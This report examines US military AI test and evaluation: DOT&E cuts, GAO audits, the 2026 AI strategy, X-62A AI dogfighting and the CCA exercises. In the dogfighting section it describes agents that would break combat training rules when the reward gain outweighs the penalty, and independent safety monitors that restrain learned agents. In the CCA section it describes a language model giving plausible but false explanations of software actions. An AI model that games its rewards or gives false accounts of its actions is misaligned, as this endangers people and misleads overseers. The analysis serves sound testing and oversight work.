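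The directive adds a test of how quickly engineers can reprogram a weapon with new data, so that they can correct unintended behaviour after fielding. It also covers updates in more detail. If the vehicle's software must pass through an "awaiting consent" state between "searching" and "firing", an update that let it skip that state might require a new operational test of the whole system. A previously approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments or targets, or to the enemy's expected countermeasures, put it outside the earlier approval. Routine retraining could therefore require new tests without a new senior review.

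By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published the new version of the directive, although the 90-day deadline had passed. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that set the deadline also ordered yearly reviews, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing, or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Yearly reviews could also lead to better tests if officials use them to add methods for the kinds of AI that the manual leaves out.

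### Guidebooks, the British rules and targeting tools

The Pentagon's manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and information systems. The Pentagon published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and another on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) that September. Both are for developmental testers, whose results operational testers can use to decide where to concentrate their own trials. The Pentagon's AI office, which the manual makes responsible for guidance and best practices on testing AI, also published a testing framework in 2024. Programmes can borrow methods from that framework, but the requirement to keep a test dataset hidden from developers comes from the manual.

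Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They are broader than the American manual, covering ethics, governance and safety throughout an AI system's life as well as testing.

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and the manual covers many kinds of software but not generative AI, so a language model that ranks targets for a headquarters may fall outside both. Yet a mistake in its list could kill as many people as a mistake by a drone. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, the directive's requirement for realistic tests could extend to the language model, but testers would still have no detailed procedure for it until DOT&E expanded the manual.

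## The Pentagon's testing workforce since 2025

The 2024 manual gives testers a great deal of work, but DOT&E lost most of its civilian posts within six months of issuing it. The Army, Navy and Air Force run their own operational tests, while DOT&E sets policy, approves the plans for major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross write in a letter to Hegseth published by Warren's office (2026).

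### The cuts at DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, and to reduce its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June 2026, examines what followed. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. People held 106 of the 126 posts at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the office had to shed at least 76 of them. By January 2026 the Pentagon had authorised 15 more posts, for a total of 45. GAO breaks the figures down by team:

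| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for May 2025 account for only 89 of the 126 posts, so the table shows the pattern of the cuts better than their full size. The cyber team has regained nearly all its posts, while the land team has about a quarter of the posts it had. There is no separate team for AI, so the land team would presumably handle a target recogniser on an armoured vehicle, and the air team would handle one on a drone.

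DOT&E's action officers follow individual weapon programmes and look for flaws. They told GAO that the cuts had left them with more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* mentions gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. A similar gap in machine learning would be hard to notice from outside. An officer who knows armoured vehicles but not AI could approve a test in which an image recogniser scored 95%, without asking whether the test and training images came from the same collection.

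The reorganisation also interrupted a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Action officers lost access to the data for about two months, just as they were taking over the work of departed colleagues. They also had fewer secure rooms for work on classified programmes. DOT&E lost its senior civilian deputy directors, whose rank had let the office deal with the military leaders of weapon programmes more as an equal. However, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. DOT&E also gained a technical director.

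The list of programmes that DOT&E oversees also shrank, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. It had ranged from 237 to 266 between 2021 and 2024. Staff shortages do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed its oversight. The remaining staff still had more to do. DOT&E had about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts, 5.8 after them and 3.8 once the total reached 45. Many posts are not for action officers, so each officer's real load is higher.

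Many programmes were never on DOT&E's oversight list. In February 2026, the services were using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying weapons, for roughly 110 efforts, and DOT&E oversaw 15 of them. Action officers worried that the services might choose this route to avoid some operational and live fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programmes in some form.

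### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth's memorandum cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E. Hegseth believed these functions impeded the rapid deployment of the best weapons. Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that the plan was for a staff of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The memorandum estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

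The argument about duplication has some force, because the services' test organisations already employ people who know the weapons, and every extra review of a test plan takes time. The DOT&E cuts removed about 1% of the Pentagon's test workforce of nearly 10,000, and none of the people who lost posts were needed to drive the vehicles or fire the missiles. The main loss was independent checking. DOT&E does not answer to the services, which have a reason to judge their own tests kindly when they want a weapon soon.

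Major weapon programmes are also taking longer. In June 2025 GAO calculated that 79 of them expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from ten years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit published that December, compares tests to the canary in the coal mine because they expose plans that were unrealistic from the start. If a test shows that a recogniser does not work in snow, the recogniser's failure causes the delay. A smaller DOT&E would speed up delivery only where its reviews were holding programmes up.

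Warren and Norcross wrote that by May 2026 the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation, and they asked who had calculated the savings.

GAO's warning is also about a risk. Action officers fear that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but Defense News points out that the audit did not confirm any such case. The audit covered roughly the first year after the cuts, and weapons take many years to reach troops, so finding a case would have been surprising. A thinly staffed office is also less likely to find the faults that would confirm the warning. Neither the harm nor the promised gain in speed has been demonstrated yet.

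### Testing in rounds, with users

GAO's December 2025 audit proposed a different way to save time. The auditors compared the Pentagon's test rules with what successful companies do when they develop products that combine hardware and software. Those companies build a first version with just enough functions to be useful, give it to users, fix what is wrong and repeat. GAO drew four practices from this:

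- Test officials help to plan a programme from the start, including how the Pentagon will buy the system.
- Developmental and operational testers work together in repeated rounds, instead of waiting for a finished design.
- Testers can use the contractor's digital twin (a computer model of the system) and digital thread (the linked record of its design and test data).
- Users give their views throughout, under an agreement that sets out how the programme will collect them.

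The Pentagon's rules for buying software and urgently needed equipment already included some of these practices, but its rules for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO also examined the plans of eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that the programmes had applied the practices.

Old reporting habits slow the work down. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had usually shared their findings only after the final report was signed, so engineers went on building around faults that testers already knew about. Money is another obstacle, because testers often depend on the programme for digital tools, which a small programme may be unable to fund. The Army uses digital models of its vehicle test ranges to run far more trials than it could hold outdoors, in weather that may not occur on the day of a live test.

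Repeated rounds of testing suit AI-enabled weapons especially well, because developers retrain models anyway. Suppose a crew tries an early recogniser and finds that it marks haystacks as missile launchers at dusk. The developers collect images taken at dusk and retrain the model, and the crew tries it again a few weeks later. Under the traditional sequence, the crew might not have found the error until the final operational test.

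Using the same crew in every round creates a problem similar to reusing test images. After five rounds, the crew knows how the recogniser tends to behave, and its developers have tuned it to that crew's complaints. Good results may therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary crew with a week's training would perform. The last round should use soldiers who have never seen the system and images that its developers have never seen.

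GAO made 13 recommendations. Most were for the Pentagon and the services to write the four practices into their rules. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO stood by all 13. The office for developmental testing had already drafted a rule that would involve testers in writing a programme's requirements, buying strategy and contract. In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft for comment, Hegseth ordered a broader reform of weapons buying that included modern test facilities, a more adaptable approach to testing and less oversight of tests. Parts of that order are consistent with GAO's advice, although GAO did not assess it. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon and the services had addressed none of the 13 recommendations by 12 August 2026.

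### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth applied the case for speed to AI in a strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth counted test and evaluation among the barriers. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon would now treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

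The board cannot waive requirements set by law, such as the statute that requires DOT&E to approve the operational test plans of major programmes. But the 2024 manual, including its requirement for an independent test dataset, is the Pentagon's own rule, so the board could presumably set much of it aside for an AI tool that is not a major programme.

Some waivers would be sensible, because a chatbot that drafts leave requests does not need the same tests as a recogniser that marks targets. A board that can quickly waive unnecessary tests will save months of work. The danger is that a waiver looks much the same on paper in both cases. Board members would need advice from somebody who knows which failures each test can catch, and DOT&E now has fewer people to give it. The board could limit the damage from a bad decision by attaching conditions, such as allowing a unit to use an untested recogniser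 to search for vehicles but not to choose targets.

The strategy also calls for the Pentagon to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. Because the deadline runs from public release, it mainly affects commercial models like those on GenAI.mil, not a recogniser that a contractor trains for one weapon. Fast deployment is useful because new models are often much better than the ones they replace, and an old model's faults stay in use while its replacement waits for approval.

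Thirty days is enough for automated tests, such as differential testing of the new model against the old one, if testers prepare them in advance. It is very little time for an operational test. To support a 1% limit on serious errors, military planners would have to try the model in 299 realistic exercises without one. At ten exercises a day, that would take all 30 days and leave no time to design the exercises, study the results or teach users where the new model is weaker than the old one.

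The Pentagon could meet the deadline and still test properly if it released each model in stages. Staff could use it for paperwork within 30 days, while headquarters that plan strikes kept the previous version until trials with users were complete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, notes that the strategy also directs the Pentagon to measure how new AI affects its missions. These measurements could help testers decide when a headquarters should switch to the new model. Under the strategy, responsible AI also includes models without supplier usage restrictions that might limit lawful military use.

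In a speech at SpaceX in January, quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning a gap between what a model does and what its users intend. This is probably right for office work, but for targeting it depends on how large the gap is, which the Pentagon can find out only by testing.

### Memorandum 11 and the defence act

In June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt commercial and open-source technology. It also directs them to make sure systems in the field are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. These requirements are close to this report's definition of intended behaviour.

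Those words will matter more if contracts include them. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four themes (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) to become requirements for suppliers. A contract could then require a company to hand over training data or evidence from its own tests. The memorandum also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. The privacy group EPIC is much less hopeful, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the passages on constitutional rights and privacy as lip service.

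Congress has objected to DOT&E's staffing. Section 904 of the 2026 fiscal year's defence authorisation act requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The section also covers contracts with outside research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. Warren and Norcross argue that the June audit shows the Pentagon is not complying. That month, DOT&E was analysing its workload in response to questions from Congress. The result should help settle whether 45 civilian posts are enough.

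According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions of the same act directed the Pentagon to integrate commercial AI, develop rules for governing it and set up teams to manage, oversee and assess models.

### Ten AI projects

GAO's October 2026 report includes a survey of ten AI projects, each from a different part of the Pentagon, including one for automatic target recognition. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after fielding, while the other seven expected continuous monitoring. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers predate the January strategy and cannot show its effects. The sample is also too small and selective to represent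 the 378 AI projects the Pentagon had counted by February 2026.

Every target recogniser fails in some conditions, so the six project teams that had identified risks in operational use may have looked harder than the four that had not. Their projects are not necessarily worse.

More worryingly, four officials said that no requirements for their project matched the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Requirements determine what a contractor has to build and what testers check. If none of them covers monitoring, the contractor does not have to install equipment that records a model's inputs and outputs. Early-stage projects can still add this equipment fairly cheaply.

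The auditors also found progress. All ten organisations had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Two of the problems they reported are directly relevant to testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit on an anonymous website, the Marine Corps said tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

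The Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's AI office, whose job is to build trust in AI through tests and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten posts. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. By April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

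The restructuring began in August 2025, when the AI office stopped reporting to the deputy defence secretary and moved under the research and engineering chief. Some analysts feared that this would sideline the office's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets it deliver AI much faster. Both could be true if the part of the office that delivers AI grows while the part that tests it waits for staff.

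Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. They also urged Congress to make the Pentagon carry out older recommendations, including one to assign responsibility and set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. Until the Pentagon identifies that workforce, it cannot easily find people elsewhere in the department to fill the gaps among its testers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the shortage could also make it harder to teach the wider force about AI, which matters because troops will have to decide when to use these systems.

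### The missing public reports

For decades DOT&E published an unclassified annual report on the weapons it oversaw. By 31 July 2026, all of those reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the protest from Warren and Norcross, who asked Hegseth what analysis the removal was based on and when the reports would return.

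DOT&E's most recent annual report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), dates from March. In it Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote that after the cuts the office had continued to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations. While the report was online, readers could compare that statement with the results for each weapon.

The argument for keeping some test results secret is reasonable, and it is stronger for AI than for most equipment. An enemy who reads that a recogniser fails under camouflage netting can use netting to hide from it. But the reports that disappeared were already unclassified, and foreign intelligence services have had years to copy them. The law quoted in the letter requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified or restricted report. Warren and Norcross say Congress always meant the public to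 have one too.

Action officers and commanders with the right clearance can still see test results. The loss mainly affects outsiders such as researchers, journalists and most of the public, who used the reports to learn whether a weapon had been tested realistically and what had gone wrong. The central question about the 2025 cuts is also harder to answer, because outsiders can no longer easily compare what DOT&E found before the cuts with what it finds now.

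## AI-flown aircraft in test flights and in operators' hands

The US Air Force has tested AI-flown aircraft in two very different ways. From late 2022, test pilots and engineers let learned programs (agents) fly a single modified F-16, the X-62A, and reprogrammed the agents almost daily. In 2026, an operational unit began exercises with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The X-62A flights had much tighter safety controls, but the CCA exercises were closer to how a force would use such aircraft in war. The X-62A's agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's 2024 manual excludes.

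### From the simulator to the jet

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. At the programme's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, eight teams' agents fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one finalist's agent, which switched between several policies, each specialised for a different part of a fight. Because an untrained agent wins too rarely to learn much from wins alone, the developers also used reward shaping, giving the agent points for partial progress such as getting behind the opponent.

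In his slides *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), an Air Force operational test commander, credits the winner with better aiming and decisions. But that agent had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the programme's agents taught themselves in "billions" of simulations, which at first had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The 5–0 score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would fight within a real jet's limits. Engineers added the structural limits before the live dogfights.

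The X-62A is a two-seat aircraft that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. An AI agent could send it the same kind of commands it had sent to a simulated jet. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that using the X-62A let the ACE programme skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft and saved at least a year.

### Fly, compare, retrain

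In December 2022, AI agents from three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the X-62A over several days. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, from various starting conditions. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. DARPA did not describe those differences.

Even a small difference between the simulator and the real aircraft can matter. Suppose the simulated jet rolls into a turn in 1 second and the real one takes 1.2 seconds. An agent that has learned in the simulator to turn at the last safe moment will turn too late every time. Engineers can find the fault by feeding the commands recorded in flight into the simulator and comparing the simulated flight path with the real one. They then correct the simulator, retrain the agent and fly again.

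The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team could fly an AI agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Engineers loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

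In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. They began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose encounters in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Fortune (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until you actually fly.

### A monitor for more than 200 limits

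The team could change the agents so quickly because the jet's safety did not depend on them. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot in the cockpit. Engineers did not change this system when they installed the AI. Gray, who flew as a safety pilot, said that things still look bad for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve. Gray also said that every flight counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

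A safety pilot alone would have been much weaker protection. If 1,200 miles per hour was the speed at which the two jets were closing, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, and a pilot who took a second to notice a mistake would have had almost no time to correct it.

Javorsek gives a general procedure for deciding whether such a system is fit for flight tests. Testers first ask whether they can predict all its outputs from physics, which they cannot do for a learned agent. They then ask whether they can keep the outputs within bounds with physical certainty. If so, they can go ahead, and the risk depends on how tight the bounds are. If not, they have to redesign the system or the test. On the X-62A, testers could not predict what an agent would command, but the trips limited what the jet would do in response.

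This method works for dangers that sensors can measure. A monitor can compare speed, height and structural load with fixed limits, but it has no equivalent limit for judging whether the aircraft ahead is hostile. The method also requires a safe backup that can take control. On an uncrewed jet, the backup would have to be simpler software or a remote operator, and testers would need to show that it could recover the aircraft.

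According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the Air Force has apparently not published how often the automatic trips activated.

### Winning within the rules

An agent can stay within every flight limit and still break rules that human pilots must follow. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a programme update in which the Pentagon says the team tested agents for compliance with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire". An agent might fail the test for firing with a friendly aircraft in the way, even if it won the fight.

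Developers can subtract points for breaking rules during training, but the right penalty is hard to set. Suppose a win earns one point, and flying closer to the opponent than the rules allow raises the chance of winning from 60% to 80%. Breaking the rule then gains the agent 0.2 points on average, so an agent that maximises its score will break it if the penalty is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3. If a better opponent appears, and the close pass raises the chance of winning from 20% to 70%, breaking the rule gains 0.5 points and a penalty of 0.3 is no longer enough. Testers therefore need to count breaches separately from wins, and to include opponents good enough that breaking the rules gains more points than the penalty removes.

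TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in DARPA's video saying there were no violations of the training rules. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials would not give the win-loss record, citing national security. Without that record, outsiders cannot judge how hard the rules were to keep, because an agent that always ran away would break none of them. Two accounts suggest that the agents did more than avoid combat. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Fortune reported that by May 2024 some versions were already beating human pilots.

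The number of flights is small. If one unchanged agent had completed 21 independent flights without a pilot taking over, testers could be 95% confident only that it would need a takeover on fewer than about 13% of flights. The actual evidence is weaker because the team kept changing the software and several agents shared the flights. The flights are better evidence for the test method, with its independent monitor and gradual steps, than for any particular agent.

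Combat would also be harder than the tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A's work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. The F-16 pilots were trying to win, but they followed the same training rules as the agent and had no reason to jam or deceive it. Colonel Valpiani of the Test Pilot School said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems.

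### Measuring trust in flight

Under DARPA's plan, a pilot would manage the wider battle from the cockpit while an agent flew the dogfight. The pilot would need to watch the agent enough to catch a fatal error, but not so much that they neglected the battle. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied this balance with nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked over to check on it, and their mental workload.

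The researchers checked these measures against conventional trust ratings and concluded that the measures could be used to track signs of trust during a flight. The researchers could not yet tell whether a pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low, because they would also need to know how good the agent was.

In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022) sets out the comparison using three probabilities. *P*(auto) is the agent's chance of success, *P*(man) is the pilot's chance without it, and *P*(trust) is the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance.

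- A pilot trusts the agent too much if *P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto).
- A pilot trusts it too little if *P*(trust) < *P*(man) < *P*(auto).

A pilot who would win 70% of fights alone should leave the agent in control only if it would win more often. If the agent wins 60% and the pilot believes it wins 80%, the pilot will wrongly leave it in control. If the agent wins 90% and the pilot believes it wins 60%, the pilot will wrongly take over. But a pilot who believes the agent wins 75% when it wins 95% will still make the right choice. Eye tracking gives some indication of the pilot's estimate, *P*(trust). Testers can measure the agent's actual chance of winning, *P*(auto), only by flying or simulating many similar fights.

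Taylor also describes early trials of cockpit displays in virtual reality. Pilots found it useful to see whether the agent assessed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, although some wanted to see only defensive assessments. A second display showed the chance of winning within 30 seconds, which was hard to compute and would help only if it was reliable. A display that calibrates trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the agent.

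In a later experiment, described in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that guided pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres, with agents that only appeared to be flying the aircraft. With the system, pilots performed better overall on their tasks, their workload fell and their trust rose. The performance and workload results are more useful than the rise in trust, which is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy.

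A simpler measure, which Javorsek takes from the makers of self-driving cars, is the number of hours between disengagements. It is easy to collect, but it depends on the pilot's habits as well as the agent's quality. Suppose an agent makes ten serious errors in 100 hours. A watchful pilot who catches all ten will disengage it once every ten hours on average. A complacent pilot who catches only two will disengage it once every 50 hours, which makes the same agent look five times better.

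Pilots may also take over when nothing is wrong. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests on a small Canadian plane that could fly with or without a pilot. During taxiing, a test pilot sometimes took over out of impatience, because the software drove more gently than a person would. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch in case of a real problem. The two pilots and three engineers rated their trust afterwards from videos and flight data, so the study is better evidence about why people intervene than about exact levels of trust. Testers who count disengagements should record the reason for each one.

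AI-flown aircraft also need many more flying hours. Javorsek cites an estimate that a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles to show it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver, and contrasts this with the Air Force's one or two test aircraft. Javorsek proposes putting autonomy into whole squadrons of crewed aircraft, with pilots supervising it. The Air Force has taken a small step in that direction by converting six more F-16s for AI tests, according to TWZ.

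### Operators take over the aircraft

The CCA programme moved on to uncrewed jets before anyone had built up hours on that scale. The Air Force wants at least 500 of them by 2032 and is buying two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, which supplied agents for the X-62A, make flight software for CCA. Public accounts of the exercises do not specify how much of this software is learned and how much engineers wrote as rules.

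The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group based in Nevada, is working out how the Air Force should use Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In April 2026 it ran an exercise with one of them, the YFQ-44A, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Operators rather than engineers or test pilots controlled the aircraft on every sortie, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

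Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that the unit operated the aircraft from a rugged laptop, using it to upload mission plans, start automatic taxiing and take-off, send new orders in flight and check data afterwards. The aircraft carried inert missiles. The unit worked from a simulated forward base without the facilities of a large airfield. Anduril said that a handful of maintainers with a few days of training were enough to keep the aircraft flying, although its own technicians also worked on it.

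In July the unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes how crews refuelled the aircraft, loaded inert missiles and launched it again. The crews were also working out how many people and how much equipment a remote base would need. The YFQ-44A flew alongside crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios.

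These exercises provided evidence on practical matters that an engineer's test might never cover, such as whether newly trained maintainers can prepare the jet for another flight. They provided much less public evidence about how well the software makes decisions in combat. The Air Force has not published how often the aircraft misinterpreted an order or needed correction from an operator.

Later tests came closer to combat. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders in flight, and the software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that CCAs running Shield AI's software have also flown in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual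 range. In early December, two aircraft of each design flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes the unit's director of operations, who expects such exercises to build trust and considers that as valuable as learning whether the radio works.

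### Experiments before a formal test

A major American weapon usually goes through initial operational test and evaluation, in which an independent team decides in advance what to measure and under what conditions. In February 2026 Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, described the programme's next steps without mentioning such a test. General Dale White told reporters that the omission was deliberate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. White preferred to call the unit's flights "operator orientation". Jensen said the unit would learn and try out ideas rather than worry about whether the system met its requirements. These remarks do not rule out a formal test later.

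Officials have good reasons to start this way. Nobody has yet worked out how a fighter pilot should command several uncrewed jets, so a formal test could measure tactics that the force will soon abandon. Operators can also find faults while they are still cheap to fix. GAO's 2025 audit of weapons testing recommended much the same approach. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, said an "85% solution" in operators' hands today was infinitely better than a perfect one that never arrived.

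Whether that is right depends on what the other 15% is. Commanders can allow for an aircraft that has less range than planned, but they cannot safely use one near their own fighters if it sometimes confuses friendly and enemy jets. A formal test with difficult cases chosen beforehand is one way to find out which kind of shortfall the aircraft has.

At Creech, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which runs the service's independent operational tests, observed the exercise and collected data. The U.S. Air Force article *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* calls this part of a "new, rapid operational testing procedure". Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, the centre's commander, said data from such exercises could inform fielding decisions well ahead of the normal process.

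Observers can learn a lot at little cost, but they depend on what the operators choose to do. Suppose the testers want to know how the aircraft behaves when it loses its radio link. In an exercise, the link might never fail, or it might fail only on easy sorties. In a controlled test, they would cut the link on a random half of the sorties and compare the results. They would also keep the software version fixed, or at least record the version used on each sortie.

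The experimental unit isn't neutral either. It belongs to Air Combat Command, which will use the aircraft, and it works closely with the manufacturers and the officials who buy them. Its members helped design the methods that a test should evaluate, and they know CCA far better than the ordinary squadrons that will receive it. None of this means that they hide faults, and they have a strong reason to find any that could kill their colleagues.

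The Air Force could recover much of the lost independence without giving up the exercises. The test centre could plan some of the sorties in each exercise, keep the scenarios secret from the unit and the manufacturers, and bring in crews who had never controlled the aircraft. It would need to do this soon to influence the first purchases. The Air Force awarded production contracts in June 2026, after the exercise at Edwards but before those at Creech and in Florida. The aircraft are not due to enter operational service until towards the end of the decade, so there is still time to correct software.

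Jensen also wants pilots to debrief the flight software after a flight by asking a language model what the software did and why. This could make exercises much more informative, but the language model's answer might be a plausible reason that had no effect on what the software did. Testers could check an answer by replaying the same inputs with the supposed reason removed. For example, if the answer is that the jet turned away because of a missile, but the jet makes the same turn in a replay without the missile, the explanation is probably wrong.

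### Crashes and their causes

On 6 April 2026, around the time of the Edwards exercise, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together and changed the software, and YFQ-42A test flights had resumed by 21 May.

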